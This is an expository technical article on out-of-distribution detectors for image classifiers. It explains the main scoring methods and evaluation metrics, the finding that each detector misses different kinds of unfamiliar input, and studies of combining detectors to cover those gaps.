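# Selective failures of out-of-distribution detectors, and the case for combining them

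## What out-of-distribution detectors measure and how selective failure is counted

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and warns when an input differs from the model's training data. In computer vision, the input may be a photograph, a medical scan or a frame from a car's camera, and the most common reason for a warning is an object whose class was not in the training set. These detectors fail selectively, missing some kinds of unfamiliar objects more often than others. One may catch nearly every unfamiliar animal but miss most unfamiliar debris, while another attached to the same model does the opposite. Selective failure is the main argument for giving safety-critical systems several detectors. Judging that argument requires knowing what each detector computes and how researchers count its misses.

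### A list of classes with no "none of these"

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes. For an input $x$ it computes one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

A classifier assigns every input one of the labels it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars. Its training did not reward it for learning how dogs differ from vehicles.

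A classifier's probabilities alone are a poor indication that an input is out of distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and on average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. They wrote that classifiers often "fail silently". Such high probabilities are partly due to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.

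Networks that label every pixel of a street scene have the same limitation. Most can assign only the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, so they have to label an animal on the road as one of them. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) built a road benchmark, *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, around this problem. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that a diagnostic system may mistake an unknown disease for a known one, and that a self-driving car may act on an arbitrary guess when it should hand control to a human.

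Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution (ID). Other inputs can differ from them through a semantic shift or a covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces a new kind of object, so none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. A covariate shift changes the appearance of inputs but not their classes, for example through image noise, a different hospital's scanner, or a cartoon cat in place of a photographed one.

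*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that brought 35 methods into one codebase, also sorts test images by how far they lie from the training data. Near-OOD images differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD images also differ in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, small photographs of other things are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Distance is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), a classifier that relies on texture, colour or background can be confident about images that share those cues with a known class, even if a different vision model places them far from the training data.

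A system often contains both an OOD detector and a separate object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names the class of each from a fixed list. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives an example. In one test photograph, the object detector put a box around an unfamiliar object and labelled it "potted plant". The system then checked the same image with SAM 3, a segmentation model that takes class names as prompts. SAM 3 did not confirm a potted plant there, so the system flagged the object as OOD. This check can also be wrong when the object detector is right. In another image, it flagged a real chair because SAM 3 found nothing there under the prompt "chair".

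### The standard scores and what slips past them

An OOD detector gives each input a single numerical score and compares it with a threshold. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) defines an input as in-distribution (ID) if its score $S(x)$ is at least $\lambda$, and as OOD otherwise. Engineers set $\lambda$ using only ID images, typically so that 95% of them are classified as ID, because they don't know in advance which OOD images the detector will encounter.

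In the formulas below, a high score $u(x)$ means that the image $x$ is unfamiliar. Most papers use the opposite sign, but this one makes the scores easier to compare. The feature vector $z$ contains the network's activations in the last layer before the logits, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $r(x)$ is a model's reconstruction of the image.

| Score | Unfamiliarity $u(x)$ | What slips past it |
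|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$ | An object with the cues of one known class and few of any other, so that one logit stands far above the rest |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$ | An object that drives at least one logit as high as familiar objects do |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$ | An object whose features lie near a class average, or stray from it only in directions where training images vary widely too |
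| k-nearest neighbours | $\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$ | An object with $k$ training images as close to it as they are to a familiar object |
| Density | $-\log p(x)$ | An image whose pixel statistics the density model rates as probable, whatever it depicts |
| Reconstruction | $\lVert x-r(x)\rVert$ | An image that the model redraws as faithfully as a familiar one |

Maximum softmax probability and energy are confidence-based scores that need only the logits. Maximum softmax probability is based on the idea that the probability spreads out across classes when none fits well. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it ranks inputs usefully, even though its values are misleading if taken literally. Unfamiliar images may get 80% or 90%, but familiar ones tend to get more.

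Energy repairs a particular defect of the softmax. Add 5 to every logit and the probabilities do not change at all, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The energy falls by 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that ordinary training pushes the energy of familiar images down, so the overall height of the logits carries information that the softmax throws away. They derive the link exactly:

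$$\log\max_c p(c\mid x)=E(x)+\max_c f_c(x)$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy. For familiar images $E$ tends to be low and the largest logit high, and in the sum the two tendencies work against each other. In one of their examples a CIFAR-10 photograph had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, which no practical threshold would separate. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

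Feature-based detectors work on $z$, one step earlier in the network. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines the Mahalanobis score by treating each class as a bell-shaped cloud of feature vectors with its own centre $\mu_c$ and a spread $\Sigma$ common to all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest centre, measured in units of that spread, so a step of a given size counts for more in directions where training images vary less.

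Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the clouds have that shape and found that they do not. Their alternative, which assumes no shape, scales every feature vector to length one, measures the distance from the new image to every training image, and takes the $k$-th smallest distance, with $k$ set to 50 for CIFAR-10.

Density and reconstruction detectors use a separate model of the images instead of the classifier. A density model assigns each image a probability density, and the detector flags images with low density. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), reconstruction detectors assume that familiar images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. A model trained to reconstruct images from that surface should reconstruct others badly.

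The density approach has a well-known failure, although it sounds the most principled. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean higher probability. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.46 bits per dimension, while house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, took 2.39. The model therefore assigned house numbers a higher probability than the kind of image it was trained on. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images.

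A better density model would not necessarily help, because how improbable an input is under the training data is a different quantity from how likely it is to have come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one variable. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar values follow a bell curve of equal width around 2. An exact model of the familiar values flags both tails, including very low values that almost never come from the unfamiliar source. A deliberately wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only high values and separates the two groups better.

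These differences suggest why detectors on the same network should miss different objects. The logits are a linear function of the features, $Wz$, where $W$ is the weights of the last layer. *CORE* (2026) points out that any component of $z$ in the null space of $W$ does not affect the logits. If an object is unusual only in that component, maximum softmax probability and energy cannot detect it, but a distance in feature space can.

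Feature distances also have a weakness: they add up every direction, including many that are irrelevant to the object being scored. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions most useful for a given unfamiliar dataset, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most on one dataset hurt on others, and choosing them requires examples of the unfamiliar objects, which nobody has in advance.

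### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks inputs. It is the chance that a randomly drawn unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly drawn familiar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on which group is called "positive". Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7% because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

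FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which group is treated as positive, and that convention differs between fields.

In image classification, familiar images are usually the positive class. The threshold is set so that 95% of them pass, and FPR95 measures misses, as the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Yang and colleagues use FPR95 this way, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In road segmentation, anomalous pixels are usually the positive class. The threshold is set to flag 95% of them, and FPR95 measures false alarms, as the share of normal pixels that are also flagged.

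Sun and colleagues report an average of 57.7% for maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, which means that the detector accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar. Chan and colleagues report 72.0% for the same score on their anomaly dataset, which means that catching 95% of the anomalous pixels would also flag nearly three quarters of the normal ones. The two figures can't be meaningfully compared, because the first measures missed unfamiliar images and the second measures false alarms on normal pixels.

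Both conventions have exceptions. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) concerns classifiers but counts false alarms, as the road papers do. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found unannounced switches between the conventions among papers that cite one another, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found that some papers never define the positive group. A reader who sees FPR95 without a definition has to look up which error it counts.

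### Two detectors with the same average

A single figure for a detector's performance can hide which types of object it misses. In an invented example, a car has two OOD detectors, A and B, and meets two types of unfamiliar object, animals and debris, in equal numbers. Detector A catches 95% of the animals and 45% of the debris, while detector B catches 45% of the animals and 95% of the debris. Both average 70%, so they would rank equally by that measure, even though A misses 55 of every 100 pieces of debris and B misses 5.

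The 70% figure holds only when animals and debris are equally common. On a road with nine pieces of debris for every animal, A would catch 50% of the objects and B would catch 90%, with no change in either detector.

A low catch rate in one cell of such a table can arise in quite different ways. All three invented patterns below have the same overall average of 70%:

| Pattern | A on animals | A on debris | B on animals | B on debris |
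|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris is hard for every detector | 95% | 45% | 95% | 45% |
| Detector B is weak on everything | 95% | 95% | 45% | 45% |
| Each detector has a blind spot | 95% | 45% | 45% | 95% |

Statisticians separate these by writing each catch rate as the sum of the overall average, a detector effect, an object-type effect, and a remainder called the interaction. When debris is hard for every detector, the type effect accounts for all the differences (25 points up for animals, 25 down for debris). When B is weak overall, the detector effect accounts for them. With blind spots, both effects are zero because A and B are equally good on average, and animals and debris are equally easy on average. The 25 points by which A falls short on debris are then all interaction, specific to that detector paired with that type.

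An engineer's best response depends on this distinction. If B is weak, the engineer should replace it. If debris is hard for both detectors, adding B to A may gain little, and using a different sensor or retraining the network is a better choice. The detectors clearly make up for each other's misses only when the failures are blind spots. In that case, a system that raises an alarm when either detector does would catch at least 95% of both types, though with up to twice as many false alarms.

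Interactions between detector and input type can be misleading because catch rates cannot exceed 100%. Suppose A catches 99% of animals and 90% of debris, and B catches 90% and 40%. B's rate falls much more on debris than A's does, so adding a detector effect to a type effect does not fully explain the rates, and the remainder is counted as an interaction. But A is better on both types, and much of the apparent interaction arises because A's rate on animals had almost no room to rise. A reversal of rank, with A ahead on animals and B ahead on debris, is stronger evidence of an interaction, since no rescaling that preserves the order of the percentages can remove it.

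Researchers can also test for hardness directly. Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar features, which no real detector can do. They attribute the oracle's errors in telling the two apart to the features themselves, and no feature-based or confidence-based score on that network can be expected to remove those errors. On a difficult near-OOD test, the largest network they tried still had more than 5% error of this kind. The dogs that a network confuses with its cats are hard in this sense, and replacing a Mahalanobis score with an energy score would not help detect them.

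Krumpl and colleagues applied the statistical separation to real results from 21 detectors on 56 differently trained copies of one network. The broad category of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, which reflects how some categories are harder to detect than others. The interaction between detector and training recipe explained another 21%, far more than either explained alone. Interactions between detectors and their circumstances therefore occur in real results as well as in invented tables, although this one involves the underlying network rather than the type of object.

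A near twin of the invented example sits in the results of Sun and colleagues. On one CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score accepted an average of 37.9% of unfamiliar images across five test sets when 95% of familiar ones passed, and energy accepted 38.0%. Their misses by test set:

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2% | 54.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 10.2% |
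| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 55.2% |
| Places (Places365) | 83.5% | 42.8% |

The ranking reverses twice, by margins as wide as those in the invented example. The tie is partly due to the choice of metric, since the energy score leads clearly by AUROC, 93.1% to 86.5%. A dataset is also a coarser category than an object type. LSUN and iSUN both consist of scenes, yet the Mahalanobis score missed two thirds of one and almost none of the other, so something besides subject matter must play a part, perhaps how the images were cropped and resized.

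### What a fair test needs

Finding a detector's blind spot requires labelling each unfamiliar object by type, and the useful types are not always the obvious ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) labelled ink marks on photographs of skin by colour and found that the Mahalanobis score detected red ink much better than black ink. If the test set had used a single "ink" label, the average result would have hidden this difference.

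The labels also have to be correct. *SAM3-O2D2* attributes one apparent error to the dataset's labelling, since the image was in the unfamiliar set but plainly showed a bottle. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 images from one of their unfamiliar sets because the images belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

Each detector should then use one threshold for all types, and all detectors should have their thresholds set at the same false-alarm rate on familiar images. A deployed system cannot choose a threshold for each type of object because it does not know what the object is. Computing FPR95 in the road convention separately for each type can break this rule without the evaluator noticing, because each type gets its own threshold, set so that the detector catches 95% of that type. A weakness on one type then shows up only as more false alarms.

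Results also depend on whether one counts pixels or objects. In the anomaly dataset of Chan and colleagues, objects fill from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so one large object can count as much as eighty small ones when scoring by pixel. Chan and colleagues therefore also score each connected anomalous region, and all the methods they tested had trouble with the smaller regions.

Dividing a test set by type can leave few objects in each group. That same dataset has 262 anomalous regions of 26 types, or about ten per type. A measured catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points with ten objects and about 9 with a hundred. A few dozen objects would probably be enough to show a gap like the one between 95% and 45%, but telling 80% from 70% by the usual statistical standards takes nearly 300 objects of each type.

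The last source of error is the network's own training, which starts from random numbers and can produce somewhat different features each time. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran 1,000 simulated experiments for each of a set of detectors, then drew five at a time, the number a typical paper would report. Which of three methods ranked first depended largely on which experiments were drawn. On one dataset and metric, every method, including the simple baseline, had a more than 15% chance of ranking first. If chance can change which method has the best average, it can more easily produce a bad result on one small category of objects. Such a result should therefore count as a blind spot only if it recurs when the network is retrained from other random seeds.

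## Early experiments in which no detector won everywhere

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers usually tested an OOD detector on pairs of datasets. They trained a model on one set of images, such as CIFAR-10, and measured how well the detector distinguished those images from another set, such as the house numbers in SVHN. A new detector typically beat earlier ones on the pairs its inventors had chosen. When researchers tested more pairs, or more unusual ones, the best detector varied from pair to pair.

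### House numbers that look more probable than photographs

The first surprise came in 2018, when a density model that Nalisnick and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher density to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The average gap was 1.07 bits per dimension, which over an image's 3,072 dimensions comes to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in density. The same thing happened when they trained on grey pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). It also happened in three different kinds of generative model. Averaging five copies of one model, each trained from a different random start, changed almost nothing.

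The cause is easiest to see in PixelCNN, which goes through an image in order and gives each pixel value a probability based on the values before it. The image's log-likelihood is the sum of the logs of those probabilities. In a patch of plain wall, each pixel is nearly the same as the last, so any model that has learned how neighbouring pixels are related predicts it well. Images of house numbers consist largely of such patches. Fur and foliage are hard to predict even for a model trained on them. The subject of the picture has little effect on the log-likelihood.

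Nalisnick and colleagues derived a version of this for a simplified form of Glow, a generative model built from invertible steps. They expanded the log-density around the average image $x_0$, which is roughly the same for both datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

Here $q$ stands for the house numbers (SVHN), $p^*$ for CIFAR-10, and each $\Sigma$ for how much the pixel values vary. The curvature term $\nabla^2$ is negative for this model. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels, so the second factor is also negative and the product is positive, whatever weights the network has learned. They say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They call the approximation crude, but it implies that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood of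 any image set, and when they tested this, the likelihood rose for both datasets.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested more directly whether simpler images receive higher likelihoods. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. Across twelve datasets, the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated at −0.90 or stronger with the image's losslessly compressed size. Ranking the images by this size alone performed about the same as ranking them by the model's likelihood.

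Their repair subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the number of bits the trained model $M$ needs, both measured per dimension:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x\mid M)-L(x)$$

The compressor acts as a second, more general model of images. The trained model encodes a house number in few bits, but the compressor uses even fewer, so $S$ is high and the detector flags the image. The table gives the AUROC for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, along with results for a simpler fix that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods.

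| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Unusual in either direction | Complexity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3% | 84.5% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 68.9% | 93.1% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 45.8% | 86.3% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 58.2% | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs of other classes (TinyImageNet) | 66.3% | 58.5% | 71.6% |

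The two-sided rule detects the digits but does worse than guessing on faces. The corrected score improves the result in every row, but its results on photographs of other classes are weaker than they look. Serrà and colleagues compared each set with the model's training images, and they also tested new CIFAR-10 photographs this way. Those should have scored 50% but scored 61.8%, so some of the 73.6% on CIFAR-100 probably reflects only that the images were new to the model. With a version of PixelCNN in place of Glow, CIFAR-100 scored 53.5%, close to guessing.

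The choice of compressor also matters, and its effect varies by dataset. The figures above use FLIF. Switching to JPEG2000 raises the figure for TinyImageNet from 71.6% to 87.5% but lowers the figure for faces from 86.3% to 70.1%.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the compressor with a second neural network. They trained this background model on copies of the familiar images in which they had changed a share of the pixels at random, typically 10% to 20%. The noise destroys the shapes of objects but leaves overall statistics such as the amount of black background. Dividing one likelihood by the other should then cancel the background $x_B$ and keep the part specific to the objects, $x_S$:

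$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

The AUROC on house numbers rose from 9.5% to 93%, and on digits against clothing from 8.9% to 99.4%. The amount of noise has to be tuned, and Ren and colleagues tuned it on other unfamiliar images, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10. They also tried the detectors on DNA fragments from bacteria discovered after the training data's cutoff. There the ratio reached only 75.5%, and the Mahalanobis score fell to 52.5%, from 94.2% on the digits.

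A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them high likelihoods. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains that density can be high in a region so thin that it holds almost no total probability. A biased coin gives a rough analogy. If heads comes up 90% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times likelier than any particular run with ten tails. Yet runs with ten tails turn up often, because there are some 17 trillion of them, while all heads almost never occurs. Simple images correspond to the all-heads run, which is also why the effect goes only one way, from complex training data to simpler unfamiliar data.

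The bias also appears in newer models than those in which researchers first noticed it. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and applies the complexity correction to them. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it in rectified flow models, a newer family. According to *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), networks of many designs rank images from simple to complex, even after training on a single sample, and earlier explanations did not account for why they all do. The bias seems to be rare in tabular data, as the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) indicates.

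*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) describes another repair, which distorts each image before scoring it. The less an image resembles a stored set of familiar images, the more strongly it is distorted. The corrected ranking held even when the density model received pure noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with stored images.

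### Sixteen pairs and two toy datasets

Detectors attached to classifiers did not fail as dramatically, but their rankings were also unstable. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran three well-known detectors under identical conditions: maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. ODIN is a variant of maximum softmax probability that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and it can also slightly change the image's pixels to raise the top probability. Tajwar and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and formed 16 pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset.

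With all the training data and no tuning on unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis score generally did best, beating maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. Maximum softmax probability won on two pairs, by only two or three points. In both, the network had trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images were similar photographs. These results alone give only limited support to the conclusion that there is "no true state of the art".

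The better evidence comes from repeating the experiment with a tenth of the training images. The Mahalanobis score then beat maximum softmax probability on only 7 pairs and ODIN on 3. Tajwar and colleagues blame its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has an entry for every pair of features and takes many images to estimate. Some of the AUROC figures behind those counts:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Training images used | Max. softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
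|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | All | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | All | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | All | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / celebrity faces | All | 74.3% | 67.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | A tenth | 60.5% | 55.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / celebrity faces | A tenth | 75.4% | 75.0% | 65.9% |

In the last two rows, the Mahalanobis score beats maximum softmax probability by 29 points on house numbers but trails it by almost 10 points on faces.

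Tajwar and colleagues built two datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals need not come from a faulty implementation. On each dataset, they compared the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point.

The first example has one class clustered around (−10, −10), another around (−2, −2), and unfamiliar points around (6.5, 6.5). All three clusters lie on one line, and the classifier's boundary runs between the two classes. A linear classifier is more confident the farther a point lies from its boundary. The unfamiliar points are farther from the boundary than any familiar point, so they get the highest confidence, and maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100%, because the unfamiliar points are about 12 units from the nearest class.

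In the second dataset the classes are sparse. One is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5) plus six stragglers near (−0.8, −0.8), and the other is a ring of fifteen points around (8, 8). The unfamiliar points surround the origin, close to the boundary, where confidence is low. Maximum softmax probability scores 100%, but the distance score reaches only 32.5%, because the stragglers are only about 1.1 units from the origin and many points on the rings are farther than that from their nearest neighbour in the training set.

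Confidence fails on unfamiliar points far beyond a known class, and nearest-neighbour distance fails when a few odd training examples lie close to the unfamiliar points. But these toy datasets don't prove that every distance score must fail somewhere. Tajwar and colleagues also averaged the distance to each class and took the smaller average, which reduces the influence of the odd examples. This method scored 100% on the second dataset and would separate the first just as well.

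Results on real images were more mixed. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data, the class-average rule beat the nearest-point rule on house numbers, 76.2% to 71.0%, but lost on LSUN scenes, 77.4% to 80.7%.

Newer detectors also fail to win on every dataset. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) did best on house numbers in the CIFAR-10 tests, but plain maximum softmax probability beat it on the Places365 scenes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) claims only that its method is competitive and stable on average, and acknowledges that others win on some datasets.

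### Three clusters around two half-moons

In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) started from the ways an input can be unfamiliar rather than from the detectors. An input can be far from the training data, which they call epistemic uncertainty, or it can lie where two classes meet, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. Distance can be measured from the training data as a whole or from the predicted class, and a point can be far from its predicted class but still within the overall spread of the data.

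One early experiment used a classifier trained on two interlocking half-moons of points, with three clusters of unfamiliar points placed around them. Cluster A is far from all the training data, cluster B is far from each class but inside the overall spread, and cluster C lies near the boundary between the classes. The experiment tested four scores, each with a threshold that passed 95% of the familiar points.

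| Score | Clusters missed | Unfamiliar points caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data | B and C | 39.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | A | 60.9% |
| Reconstruction error from each class's main directions of variation | C | 80.9% |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest training points | A and B | 15.0% |

Each detector's misses follow from what its score computes. A single distribution fitted to both moons also covers the space between them, so it misses points in B and C. The classifier's confidence is high far from the decision boundary, so the confidence score misses points in A. Fitting a distribution to each class separately detects points in B but misses those in C, which lie too close to one of the classes. The neighbours of a point in A or B can all belong to one class, so a score based on whether neighbours' labels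 agree can miss both regions.

Kaur and colleagues then combined the scores, adding one at a time. Label disagreement alone caught 15.0% of the out-of-distribution points. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 54.1%, the class-wise reconstruction error to 95.9%, and the softmax score to 99.5%. The combination also passed 95% of familiar points, so the gain did not come from more false alarms. However, the clusters were designed to differ in the ways these scores measure.

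For images, they combined refined versions of the same four scores in a weighted sum. A small classifier learned the weights from 1,000 samples of familiar images and artificially disturbed copies of them, so in the main tests the method needed no real unfamiliar data. On a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected 85.9% of house numbers, compared with 72.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 44.7% for maximum softmax probability. On two other unfamiliar sets, the Mahalanobis score alone detected more than 94%, and the combination added about one percentage point.

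The combination did not win everywhere either. When the classifier had trained on house numbers, the Mahalanobis score alone beat the combination on all three unfamiliar sets, though only narrowly on two of them. In a separate comparison on house numbers, a single detector that used a differently trained network caught 97.2%, compared with 82.9% for the combination, so better features can sometimes improve detection more than additional scores do.

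The combination's most interesting gain was on four CIFAR-100 classes that resemble classes in CIFAR-10: sea, road, bee and butterfly. With a ResNet-34 network, maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score each caught 37% to 39% of these images, and the combination caught 61.1%. However, the weights for this test came from a small sample of the unfamiliar images. In the same series, the combination caught only 17.4% of STL-10, another set of photographs. The overlap between the datasets makes this result less serious, since STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Tajwar and colleagues left that pair out for this reason.

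Kaur and colleagues tested the scores one by one and found that what a score missed depended on the network. They trained a DenseNet and a ResNet-34 on images of house numbers, then used reconstruction error to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. It caught 5.3% of them on the DenseNet and 88.2% on the ResNet-34. Anyone choosing scores to cover each other's gaps would have to choose again for each network, a difficulty that later combined detectors shared.

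### Tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on another

Many detectors have settings that work best when engineers can tune them on the kind of unfamiliar images the detector will face, but those images aren't available in advance for a deployed system. When Tajwar and colleagues chose ODIN's settings using house-number images, its AUROC on those images rose from 55.5% to 93.5% on the CIFAR-10 network trained with a tenth of the data.

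Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already proposed OD-test, a protocol that avoids tuning a detector on the same kind of unfamiliar images used to test it. It uses three datasets. The detector learns from the first, which contains familiar images. The second contains unfamiliar images for choosing the threshold and other settings. The third contains a different kind of unfamiliar images, which are used for the test. One run might use handwritten digits as the familiar images, pictures of clothing for tuning, and letters for testing. The procedure repeats this for all compatible combinations of datasets and averages the accuracy. Each test uses equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing gives 50%.

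They compared 308 such triplets with 46 ordinary pairs, in which tuning and testing use the same kind of unfamiliar image. Counting all method variants, they ran more than 10,000 experiments. The clearest result came from a plain classifier trained to distinguish familiar images from those in the tuning set. It was almost perfect on pairs but fell to 68% on triplets, because it had learned what separated those two datasets and little about unfamiliarity in general. Methods with more freedom to fit the tuning set generally had larger drops.

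ODIN performed best on the larger, more realistic images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. Nearest neighbours computed on raw pixels matched or beat the other methods on small greyscale images but did little better than guessing on large photographs. A reconstruction detector was nearly perfect on handwritten digits but deteriorated quickly on harder datasets. PixelCNN++, the density model, did worse than guessing in some settings, which agrees with the house-number result. A deep ensemble of five networks did not stand out, even though it took far more computation to train than a single network.

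These accuracies are a harsher measure than AUROC, and the two are not comparable. A detector can rank a new kind of image correctly and still lose accuracy because the threshold chosen on clothing is wrong for letters. OD-test combines ranking errors and threshold errors, which makes it a fair test of a deployed system but makes it hard to tell which error a method has. Setting the threshold on familiar images alone avoids this threshold error, but it does not help with other settings, such as ODIN's pixel perturbation or the weights of a combined detector.

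### Datasets in place of objects

All the image experiments used whole datasets as their types of unfamiliar input, which mixed differences in subject with differences in resizing, smoothness and contrast. Kaur and colleagues singled out four CIFAR-100 classes, including bees and roads, but reported only a combined detection rate for the four.

An average over a mixed dataset can also hide classes on which a detector fails. With full training data, the Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 89.7%. Because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of equal size, that figure is the mean of a hundred separate AUROCs. They could all be 89.7%, or ninety could be 94% and the other ten 51%, which is close to chance. Researchers had to score each unfamiliar class separately to tell these cases apart, as later tests did.

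## Sixty-four unfamiliar classes and fifty-six ways of training the classifier

Scoring each unfamiliar class separately requires a test set with reliable labels. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built one called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 other classes, including tree-kangaroos, staplers, crème brûlée and two kinds of cyanobacteria. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image and removed any that showed even part of an object from the 1,000 known classes.

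They were strict about which classes counted as unfamiliar. Sumatran orangutans did not, because ImageNet-1K has a class called "orangutan", even though the Latin name attached to it covers only the Bornean species. They chose the 64 classes for variety and difficulty, not at random, so a detector's results on individual classes are more informative than its average, which does not estimate how often it would fail in use.

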